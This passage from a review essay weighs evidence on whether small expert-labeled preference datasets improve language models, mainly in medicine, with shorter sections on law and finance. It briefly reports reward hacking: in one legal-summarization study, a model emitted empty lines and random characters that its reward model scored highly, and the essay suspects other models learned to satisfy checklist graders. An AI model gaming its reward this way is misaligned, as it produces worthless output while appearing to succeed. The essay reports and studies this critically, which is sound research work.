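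They suspect that existing datasets are too narrow, rely too much on labels from language models, and lack quality control. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found signs of poor quality control in public datasets for DPO. In four of the five datasets they examined, a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The reward model is surely wrong about some of these, and some pairs contain two nearly identical responses. Still, the researchers filtered the five datasets into a mixture 30 percent smaller than the best of them, and models trained on the mixture scored higher on key benchmarks.

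Liu and colleagues divided the checking between people and language models. The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round:

1. People labeled a set of pairs under a strict protocol, and the researchers tested the current reward model on them.
2. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, a search program found up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. It found fewer for pairs that the model ranked correctly with confidence.
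3. Several language models labeled these new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in front of them as examples.
4. The researchers trained the reward model again on the labels from the language models.

The second stage involved no people. Reward models and language models from the first stage screened the rest of the pool. One filter, for instance, kept a pair only if its original label agreed with a reward model trained purely on human-checked data and with at least one other automatic judge. Training on the 26 million pairs that remained produced an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. In a preliminary run, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best, a 70-billion-parameter model.

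The human share of this work was small but hard to replace. In the first round, checking by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and checking by people raised it by 2.3. How the people worked made a large difference:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
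| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Each row used a different group of pairs, and the choice of group alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the second row may be noise. Labels from people who just read two responses and picked one produced almost no measurable improvement. The improvement came when people had guidance and looked things up, which fits Xing's account of annotators who miss hidden errors because they don't pay enough attention. A physician's label might be more useful than an ordinary annotator's even without guidance or research, but the experiment gives a developer good reason to ask how the physicians who labeled an old set made their choices.

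### The chosen response matters most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, for DPO, the quality of the chosen response in a pair matters far more than that of the rejected one. This suggests that a developer with little money for checking would gain more from checking the chosen responses.

Their theory starts from how often each response occurs in the data. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected responses that are $y$. Assume that the dataset pairs chosen and rejected responses independently. Now take two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts each outcome as often as it occurs, which requires

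$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Since this must hold for any two responses, the trained model satisfies

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and the exponent amplifies the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a response is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its probability relative to that of a response equally common in both groups rises by a factor of about 58. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but the formula shows how a slight tendency in the labels could become a strong tendency in the model.

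A good answer that appears in neither group has no ratio. Pan and colleagues prove that its probability doesn't change during training, but this can hold exactly only if training adjusts each response separately. In a real network, responses share parameters, so the probability may rise or fall, but no pair specifically trains the model to raise it.

The researchers tested the main conclusion on an 8-billion-parameter model with two public sets of 4,603 and 41,633 prompts. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the researchers built pairs from responses with different ranks. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM as the judge. The model scored 12.7 on it before DPO.

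On the larger collection, improving the chosen response from second-worst to best, while keeping the worst response as the rejected one, raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always the chosen one and only the rejected one varied, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. In another test, widening the gap by substituting worse rejected responses, with the chosen responses fixed, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

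This weakens one argument for small expert sets, that choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. If both answers are mediocre, DPO will pull the model toward a mediocre answer. Physicians could correct the chosen answers before training, but each pair would cost much more. Quality here was a reward model's score, so the result may not hold for the qualities that physicians care about.

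### When a few thousand examples are enough

The best-known claim for small datasets comes from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully selected example answers, with no preference pairs, and got a capable assistant. They argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in its original training and needs fine-tuning mainly to learn how to present it.

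Later results support the claim about knowledge better than the claim about the number of examples. When Pan and colleagues trained their model to imitate the best response to each prompt, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 62.1 to 60.4 with the smaller collection and to 61.6 with the larger. Its AlpacaEval score rose to 18.7 with the smaller collection and 35.8 with the larger, so further gains were evidently possible beyond the smaller collection's 4,603 examples. However, the two collections differ in more than size.

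Feng and Yang (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, though with GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019. They trained it to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 78.7 percent with 2,830 examples, 83.9 percent with 28,300 and 88.7 percent with 283,000. GPT-2 could barely do the task before this training, and it needed far more than 1,000 examples. *LIMA* started from a much larger model, so the two findings are compatible.

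The most direct evidence that a small set of preference pairs is enough comes from *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025). They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to meet several requirements at once, such as a word limit and a particular ending. The model met 71.9 percent of the requirements in a benchmark before this training, 80.6 percent after training on 5,000 pairs, 80.9 percent after 15,000 and 80.3 percent after 20,000.

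But the researchers got the extra pairs by sampling more responses to the prompts they already had. The flat result suggests that more comparisons within the same situations stop helping quite early. The experiment didn't test whether pairs about new situations would help. The training also lowered accuracy on school math problems from 87.5 to 84.3 percent.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of pairs at 14,000 and varied the method of selecting them. With ordinary pairs, DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 34.0 to 40.4. With better pairs it reached 45.7, so almost half the total gain came from selection. The largest part of the gain from selection, about 2.5 points, came from using pairs in which the preferred response was very good, the other was moderately worse, and only one of the two came from the model in training.

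In this study by He and colleagues, a language model supplied all the scores. The model produced slightly worse training data when it had detailed guidelines for each task, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite for people. The study didn't vary the number of pairs under its best recipe, but He and colleagues expect that more pairs would help.

A developer can also start with a large set and discard part of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate the value of a pair $d$ from its influence on held-back validation pairs:

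$$\text{influence}(d)\approx\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla\ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on that pair, which determines how a training step on it changes the model's parameters, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient on the validation pairs. If the product is positive, a small step that reduces the loss on $d$ also reduces the loss on the validation pairs. In trials with 5,000 pairs and two small models, the middle third of pairs by influence worked best, although one would expect the highest third to be the most useful. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking new pairs, and the highest third led to overfitting.

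Computing influence exactly is slow, so the researchers used two faster estimates to select between 50 and 64 percent of UltraFeedback. An LLM judge preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the selected pairs to its starting version in 84 percent of comparisons. The figure was 78 percent after training on the full dataset and 75 percent after training on a random selection of the same size. Having fewer pairs was therefore no advantage in itself, and the selected set still contained tens of thousands. The method also relies on validation pairs to choose the training pairs, so a developer who used it for medicine would need physicians to label validation pairs that cover the right cases.

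### Reusing pairs

Extra passes through the same data improve a model much less than new examples do. Feng and Yang compared the two in their question-matching task, giving each option about the same training time. Two passes through 283,000 examples gave an F1 score of 86.2, and ten passes through 28,300 gave 82.3. Doubling the training time on the smaller set, to 20 passes, raised the score only to about 82.9. This was supervised training on labeled examples. ClinAlign made a similar comparison with medical questions.

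Their experiment with preference pairs is relevant more often but provides much weaker evidence. They trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen response and the model's attempt as the rejected one. They scored the results with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences match the original.

| Preference pairs | Different prompts | Change in score |
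|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | +0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | +0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 0 |

In the last row, the model scored best before DPO began. Feng and Yang think that using five pairs per prompt made the model focus too much on a narrow set of prompts. That is plausible, but changing the random seed alone typically moved the score by about 0.28, so all three results could be due to chance. At most, they are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that extra responses to old prompts add little.

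Zhang and colleagues found that a preference pair that helps one model can harm another. The pairs their method picked for different models overlapped more within a model family than between families. A set filtered for one model may therefore be a poor fit for a new one.

Even so, responses from other models do not always hurt training. He et al. compared pairs written entirely by the model in training, pairs written entirely by other models, and pairs with one response from each. The mixed pairs did best, and the pairs written entirely by other models came second, 1.4 points behind. This result is more favorable to old pairs than the CroCo result.

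The mixture did worse than no DPO at all when every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one came from the model in training. The average over three benchmarks was 15.9, compared with 16.9 before any DPO and 29.4 for the ordinary mixture. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognize which model wrote a response instead of how good it was, and that training suppressed the model's own way of writing.

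Pan and colleagues used almost the same setup without any collapse, reaching 37.6 on AlpacaEval. They generated new rejected responses from the current model during training, which may explain the difference. Training then stops correcting a mistake once the model stops making it, whereas training on a fixed set of rejected responses continues to correct it. In a separate experiment, they replaced 10 percent of a high-quality dataset with pairs that included the model's own responses, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. The same change to a low-quality dataset raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

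For the imagined developer, this suggests having the new model answer some of the old prompts and asking physicians to label the answers, because the old chosen responses may be worse than what the new model would write unaided. When Pan and colleagues used the smaller collection with poor chosen responses, the model's score for following instructions dropped from 74.3 to 66.5.

### What the benchmarks measure

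The same run raised the model's AlpacaEval score, which comes from an LLM judge, from 12.7 to 15.2, so a developer who looked only at that score would have reported an improvement.

The choice of judge can determine how much data seems to be enough. Wang and colleagues used their 72-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 256 answers, then scored the picks on two benchmarks with LLM judges. Results were best after 600,000 training pairs on AlpacaEval, whose raw scores strongly favor long answers, but kept improving up to 10 million pairs on Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers.

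Gains also tend to be largest when a language model judges the responses. In He and colleagues' study, better selection of pairs added 8.7 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.6 on a set of math, coding and reasoning tests. Since language models also labeled the training pairs, part of the larger gain may reflect preferences shared by the labeling and judging models.

Of the tests in these experiments, GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, comes closest to measuring professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues used an existing version that pairs one right answer with one wrong one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Without the forum stage, their largest model scored 57.7 percent after 7,000 preference pairs and 62.5 percent after 800,000. Even large amounts of general preference data did little to help a reward model recognize correct answers to hard questions.

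None of the experiments used labels from physicians or lawyers, or measured how often a model makes dangerous mistakes. Their safety tests mostly cover harmful requests rather than wrong advice in response to reasonable questions.

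## Experiments with small expert-labeled sets in high-stakes fields

Medical researchers have come much closer to the imagined developer's project. Physicians supplied some of the judgment in most of their experiments, but language models usually wrote the responses and often also drafted the criteria or graded the results. Any gain therefore reflects both human and machine judgment, and separating out the physicians' contribution takes some work.

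### From public votes to physicians' rules

Lyu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to reuse general preference data in medicine. They started with 103,575 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and a second public collection, then used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 that called for medical knowledge. Three physicians relabeled each pair of answers, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from their majority choice. Two physicians then corrected and audited the rubric, taking 1.34 rounds on average to agree and never more than three.

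The $15,000 bill covered 632 hours of physicians' time at $24 an hour, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example. Each example involved three choices and an average of 1.34 rounds of correcting and auditing, or between five and six tasks. If the 632 hours cover all of these tasks, physicians spent an average of less than a minute on each. In the general-purpose experiments, human labels helped most when the people giving them looked things up. A minute leaves little time for that, so the low price may have come with lower-quality labels.

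Physicians still can't go through a rubric for every question a model might learn from, so the researchers condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. They sorted the criteria by situation, using the scheme they had developed with physicians. GPT-5.1 then summarized each group of about 60 similar criteria in one sentence, and repeated this until there were few enough sentences for physicians to edit. One principle covers questions that only an examination or a test can settle. The answer should state this, avoid a firm diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk next step.

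For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric. The researchers did this for 16,872 more medical questions without physicians writing any of the rubrics.

### What the physicians' corrections added

Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the rubrics using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model wrote eight answers to each question, an LLM judge scored each answer against the rubric, and training made the answers that scored above the average for the eight more likely. The physicians' preferences affected training only through the rubrics.

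The main tests were HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and its hardest subset, HealthBench-Hard. The last two columns of the table come from another medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | All of HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
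| AI-drafted | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| From principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the model gained 17.7 points with physician-revised rubrics and 16.0 with the unrevised AI drafts. Both gains reflect the physicians' judgment, because GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts knowing which response the physicians preferred. The 1.7-point difference therefore doesn't measure their full contribution. Measuring it would take a further run with drafts based on the public's votes, or on no votes, which the researchers did not do.

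The corrections made more difference elsewhere. On HealthBench as a whole, the AI-drafted rubrics raised the score by 6.3 points, and the physicians' corrections added another 4.1. The safety score was 3.6 points lower with the corrected rubrics, although Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behavior more consistent. They also conclude that reasoning changed little. The AI-drafted rubrics did leave the reasoning score unchanged, but it rose by 6.9 points with the corrected ones. They report no repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

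Rubrics built from the principles did about as well as rubrics that physicians had corrected one by one. This suggests that a small amount of expert work can be reused across many cases if the experts explain their reasons. A preference label alone doesn't include those reasons.

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench-Hard, passing OpenAI's o3 at 31.6. But the training resembled the test, since both score answers against a checklist. The researchers also chose their LLM judge partly because it agreed with HealthBench's usual grader on 88 percent of 11,446 judgments. A model trained this way may be learning to satisfy this kind of grader as well as to help patients.

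### Two tests of reuse

Lyu and colleagues also tried having a model imitate expert material, the simplest way to reuse it. They split HealthBench at random into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. For each training question, GPT-5.1 read the physicians' rubric and a clinician's ideal answer, then wrote three new answers designed to score well. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on these 9,000 answers in two passes.

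The model's score on the training questions rose from 41 to about 52 percent, with nearly all of the gain in the first pass. Its score on the test questions fluctuated with no lasting gain. Both sets of questions came from the same pool, so the model failed to apply what it had learned even to questions of the same kind. The researchers blame supervised fine-tuning, so they turn to reinforcement learning. However, they did not try reinforcement learning on the same 3,000 questions, so the data may be partly responsible.

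Their second test compared training on more questions with repeating fewer questions more often. Each run used the same amount of computation, enough for two passes through 20,000 questions, four through 10,000, eight through 5,000 or forty through 1,000. The score on HealthBench-Hard rose with every increase in the number of distinct questions, most steeply between 1,000 and 5,000. The researchers used the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run, so the smaller sets' lower scores were not merely the result of training for too long.

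This agrees with the GPT-2 experiments on question matching, and the slowing gains fit the theory. About 70 percent of the questions in the pool had rubrics built from the principles, so the larger runs mostly added new situations and used relatively little new physician time.

The main runs usually stopped improving within 20 training steps, at a batch size of 64, which is hard to reconcile with the other reported details. If that means 64 questions per step, those runs used only about 1,300 questions, fewer than a fifth of those physicians had worked on. The gain from 24.4 to 27.2 would then depend on which questions the researchers added, since the model would not have seen more questions in total.

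The principles can also help without any training. When models used them to write a rubric for each question and then revised their own answers, scores on HealthBench-Hard rose for several models and leveled off after a few revisions. A developer could apply such principles to a new model on the day of its release, which is harder to do with old preference pairs.

### Four clinical tasks with one method after the other

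Savage and colleagues compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. Each dataset had fewer than 6,000 examples, including those held back for testing. The last two columns give scores for the original model, after SFT, and after DPO, in that order.

| Task and measure | Training examples | Source of the preferred answer | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections (F1) | 300 | Physicians | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
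| Board exam questions (% correct) | 4,095 | Exam answer key | 7 → 28 → 36 | 22 → 33 → 40 |
| Summarizing hospital notes (1 to 5) | 4,500 | GPT-4 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Who should answer a message (F1) | 1,300 | One physician | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Is the message urgent (F1) | 1,300 | One physician | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

(For Mistral's 0.52, the paper gives 0.58 in another place.)

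Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was enough for identifying urinary infections, where the explicit rule was white cells in the urine plus symptoms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) clearly improved results further on exam questions, summaries and deciding who should answer. It helped one model judge urgency but not the other. DPO also needed two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while the rejected answers in DPO help a model recognize subtler patterns. The gain on patients' messages required no extra expert information, because only two answers were possible and knowing the right one meant knowing the wrong one. DPO made better use of the same 1,300 labels, which is useful for a developer with a small set.

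The results are weaker evidence about physicians' preferences than the table might suggest. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred version, Llama 2 wrote the rejected one, and GPT-4 graded the outcome, so the higher scores partly measure how far a model had moved toward GPT-4's preferences. For the patients' messages, one physician labeled both the training data and the 200 test messages, so the score of 0.74 measures agreement with that physician on messages that were clear enough to keep.

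Physicians graded the exam answers, and two of them agreed on 97 percent of the grades. Llama 3 started at only 7 percent, so some of its early gain may have come from learning what form of answer the graders expected. After both stages, the better model still got 60 percent of the questions wrong. Both models are small and old, and a current model would start far higher and might gain less.

### The infertility study

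Liu and colleagues studied infertility care using 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China, and held back 821 for testing. An 8-billion-parameter medical model read each patient's history and had to give the type of infertility, a diagnosis, a treatment, a regimen of drugs to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose. The decisions in the patient's chart counted as the correct answers.

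The researchers first trained the model to imitate the charted decisions and the reasoning GPT-4o had written to explain them. They then selected 1,678 training cases, with extra weight on rare and confusing ones. They used these cases to train one copy of the model by DPO and another by GRPO, which rewarded answers that matched the chart.

On average across three of the decisions (type, treatment and regimen), the SFT model was right 76.7 percent of the time, the DPO model 76.0 percent and the GRPO model 77.1 percent. The GRPO model led by less than half a point. Its only clear improvement on these decisions, 2.7 points on the choice of treatment, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

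That average leaves out diagnosis, which DPO made much worse. The share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis fell from 87 percent after SFT to 41 percent after DPO. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen a loss of 0.7 points and had little reason for concern.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether more passes through the preference pairs would help DPO:

| Passes through the pairs | Type correct (%) | Treatment correct (%) | Regimen correct (%) | Average dose error (units) |
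|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 72 | 12 | 38 | 55.5 |
| 10, with early stopping | 53.6 | 9.4 | 18 | 58.5 |

After two passes over the preference pairs, the model chose the right treatment for 12 percent of patients, while always answering "standard IVF" would have been right for about 59 percent. This is the most direct evidence in medicine on the effect of repeating them. It comes from one dataset with one set of training settings, so it doesn't prove that a second pass always does harm, but a developer would be unwise to run one without retesting the model.

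The expert review covered 100 cases. The two specialists picked the SFT model's plan as the best in 51.2 percent of reviews, the GRPO model's in 26.2 percent, and the charted plan in 22.6 percent. Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", in which training raises the measured score but lowers the quality clinicians see.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The two specialists agreed poorly with each other, and both co-wrote the paper. One favored the SFT model over the GRPO model in 77.5 percent of head-to-head comparisons and the other in only 54 percent, so most of the gap comes from one person. When they rated the answers on a five-point scale, the two models differed by about a tenth of a point, which was not significant after correction. They never reviewed the DPO model, so the study has no expert evaluation of preference training.

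The specialists' feasibility ratings for the treatment plans barely depended on whether the dose matched the chart. The SFT model's plans averaged 4.23 when it did and 4.19 when it didn't. Perhaps several doses were reasonable and the chart recorded only one. Or perhaps the reviewers were judging how well the plan read and did not check the dose closely. If the second explanation is right, labels from such reviewers would teach a model to write convincing plans.

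### Pairs that no physician compared

Asking physicians to compare responses is expensive, so some researchers treat anything a physician wrote as the chosen response and get the rejected one from a weak model. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) built between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs this way. The chosen responses were physicians' replies from a public collection of medical conversations. The rejected ones came from an 8-billion-parameter model that was told to answer the same patients as a non-expert, keep to general guidance and avoid a detailed diagnosis.

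Bhujel was mainly interested in privacy and added noise during training to limit how much any patient's record could affect the model. The versions without noise test the pairs most directly. Compared with SFT alone, adding a reward model and reinforcement learning left accuracy on biomedical research questions about the same (63.6 percent against 64.2). In automatic checks, fewer answers contained unsupported statements (0.8 percent against 2.2), but more gave harmful advice (6 out of 500 against 1). With privacy noise, a jury of three language models scored the version with the preference stage higher overall (2.86 against 2.48), but no clinician judged the answers from any version.

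These pairs make the comparison too easy. A reward model can rank nearly all of them correctly by detecting which response is vague, and none of them tests it on two competent answers, one of which contains a dangerous mistake.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in models that read medical images, using reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own output as the rejected ones. The model learned to copy the length of the references. It became better at telling chosen from rejected responses, but its medical accuracy stalled. This looks like the failure in general-purpose training when another model wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one.

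Their own method, which edits only the clinically decisive words, beat ordinary DPO by about 5 points on average for both models they tried. The method also used altered images and a different penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the gain can't be attributed to the edited text alone.

### Stretching a small number of judgments

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) used 3,000 training pairs from an online medical consultation service, the same scale as the imagined developer's set. Their reward model compares two responses and gives a verdict with reasons instead of a score. For each pair, they had the model write several verdicts, then trained it to prefer the ones that matched the label. If two of five verdicts are right, pairing each right one with each wrong one gives six new training pairs.

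The resulting model ranked 83 percent of held-out medical pairs correctly, compared with 68 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on the same 3,000 pairs. So a small set can yield much more than the usual method gets from it. But GPT-4o scored 81 percent without this training, and with only 500 held-out pairs, a 2-point lead could easily be chance. The data also came mainly from a single specialty or disease area, and the dataset's description doesn't identify who judged the original pairs. Multiplying the pairs adds the model's reasoning but no further information from the people who judged them.

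Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, extended physicians' work to cover 50,000 examples. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each question, and physicians corrected the rubrics in batches of 500. Each batch of corrected rubrics served as examples for the next, until 96 percent of rubrics passed the physicians' review. GPT-4.1 judged which criteria each response met, and its judgments matched experts' 93 percent of the time.

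Under these rubrics, whichever of two responses has fewer safety violations ranks higher, no matter how much better the other is otherwise. An ordinary preference label can't express this rule.

Licensed physicians labeled all 795 test cases. The 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the physicians' rankings on 86.6 percent of response pairs, compared with 76.4 percent for GPT-5 and 64.3 percent for the base model before training. The reward model missed about 13 percent of safety violations. Its training and test rubrics came from the same process, which probably raised its scores.

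According to the abstract, the new reward model also improved a language model's accuracy by 22.3 percent and its safety by 21.7 percent. Those figures almost exactly match the gaps between the reward model and the base model in ranking responses, so they may describe better ranking, which is easier to achieve than better answers. Geng and colleagues separately report that, on HealthBench, a language model trained with their rewards beat models trained on other medical preference data.

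### Law and finance

There is much less evidence outside medicine. The most useful legal experiment is in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025). The researchers trained two small models on rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court, including 2,013 rulings with summaries by lawyers, and then added preference training. An attorney ranked the summaries that five versions of the models wrote for 25 rulings. The table compares those ranks with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with the lawyer's.

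| Version | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Attorney's average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 2.20 |
| GPT-SW3, SFT only | 0.283 | 2.36 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 |
| Llama 2, SFT only | 0.306 | 3.52 |
| GPT-SW3, DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 |

The automatic measure almost exactly reversed the attorney's ranking. DPO scored best, but the attorney liked its summaries least. Early reinforcement learning runs also showed a crude form of overoptimization, in which the model wrote empty lines and random characters that the reward model scored highly. Harðarson and colleagues conclude that preference training improved legal accuracy but not the quality of the Icelandic. Neither that conclusion nor the attorney's ranking is secure, because the evaluation relied on one main evaluator and 25 rulings.

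*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of 940 training pairs, but language models chose the preferred responses. Experts wrote only the 100 underlying questions, on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The training taught models to favor answers that keep to the supplied documents, and to favor declining to answer when the documents don't settle the question. Accuracy rose by up to 25.6 points, provided that the researchers balanced response lengths and mixed in general-purpose pairs.

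Training mainly on Victorian law also improved accuracy on questions about American housing law by 16.2 points. This is some evidence for reusing the data for another purpose. The habit of checking an answer against the documents applies in any jurisdiction, even where the law is different.

Other projects rely even less on professionals' choices. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) draws its roughly 39,000 training pairs from exam questions and reference answers, while *LexReward* (2026) creates pairs by scoring model-written answers against rubrics. For *Fin-Ally* (2025), a financial assistant, GPT-3.5 wrote the responses and two financial experts validated them. *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (2026) uses no expert labels and has a judge model rank advice by what happened afterward. Ranking by outcome is attractive where results arrive quickly, but it is a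 poor option in medicine if a patient would have to be harmed before bad advice could be identified.

None of these soundly tests what a few thousand choices by lawyers or financial advisers can do. For now, conclusions about those fields have to rely on the medical results, and the Icelandic study is a reason to draw them cautiously.

### From benchmark points to patients

None of the medical experiments followed patients who used a trained model. Lyu and colleagues trained on questions from real users, but they did not study whether a reader would understand the new answers or act on them. A score of 27 instead of 5 on HealthBench-Hard means the model met many more of the physicians' criteria, but it doesn't measure how many people would have gone to hospital in time.

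The infertility study counted the charted plan as correct whether or not the patient became pregnant, so its correct answers have no known connection to patient outcomes. A model that proposed a better plan would have lost points. Judging the plans would require data on pregnancies and on complications, such as a dangerous overreaction to the stimulating drugs.

The same study suggests that an average can hide harmful errors. In 67 of their 400 judgments, the two specialists found that an answer contained unsupported statements. Most were harmless, such as an invented breast cyst that didn't change the plan. Ten could have caused harm if someone had acted on them, for example by leading to unnecessary treatment. A physician might catch an error that a patient would follow, but Liu and colleagues consider the error rate too high even for a model that only assists a physician.

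## Comparisons of expert, lay and AI labels

Several researchers have had different groups judge the same responses to see what changes when an expert labels a pair instead of someone else.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested the dataset creators' assumption that annotators within a group don't differ and found it false, since the two experts on an item disagreed about half the time.

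When a group splits, its label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha tried several rules, and experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of items, depending on the rule. The main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2 percent, or about 265 items. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

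Jha regards 9.2 percent as a minimum because items with unanimous groups are probably easier. The 2.5 percent figure is consistent with this because it comes from counting every split group as a tie, which divides the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 items.

One might expect the groups to differ mainly when the two responses are about equally good. Jha sorted all the items by the gap in quality between the two models and found almost no pattern. The groups' labels differed on 48 percent of items when the models were closely matched and on 51 percent when they were far apart. (These rates are higher because they include items on which a group split.)

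A second dataset, MT-Bench, makes it less certain that expertise explains the reversals. Its creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same responses. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels for 30.5 percent and chose opposite winners for 8.5 percent. This reversal rate was almost as high as in MultiPref, even though no crowdworkers took part. Some of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers may therefore be what would occur between any two groups of annotators.

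### Why the rankings stayed the same

In both datasets, the six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers supplied the labels. Disagreements over individual comparisons can largely cancel out in a model's win rate. For example, if a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and the two groups name opposite winners in 92 of them, its win rate is the same under both sets of labels when experts favor the model in 46 of the 92 and its opponent in the other 46. If the split is 56 to 36, the win rate changes by only 2 percentage points.

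The actual changes in MultiPref ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.8, and most models were at least 2.5 points from the next in the ranking. One pair was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that it had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change rank is 86 percent, and with twenty it is almost certain. The stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't matter who labels the data.

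Training uses the labels one pair at a time, and each pair pushes the model toward its recorded winner. If the 9.2 percent rate applied to a set of 3,000 pairs, 276 of them would push the model in opposite directions depending on who labeled them. Jha conjectures that reward models pick up differences that a ranking hides, but the only item-by-item use of labels that Jha tested was checking LLM judges against them.

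The conjecture is plausible, but how much it matters in practice depends on which pairs are reversed. A reward model applies the same parameters to every pair, so if the reversals are random, they will partly cancel out in training too. If they follow a pattern, such as experts rejecting answers that omit a warning, the reward model will learn a different standard. Someone could test this by training two reward models on MultiPref, one with each group's labels.

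### Recycled labels in medicine

The difference appears larger in medicine. Physicians who relabeled general-purpose pairs for Lyu and colleagues matched the original users' labels only 60 to 64 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

Some of that mismatch would occur between any two physicians. All three physicians agreed on 55.2 percent of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed on about 70 percent of pairs on average. An ordinary user's label therefore matched a physician's 6 to 10 percentage points less often than another physician's label did.

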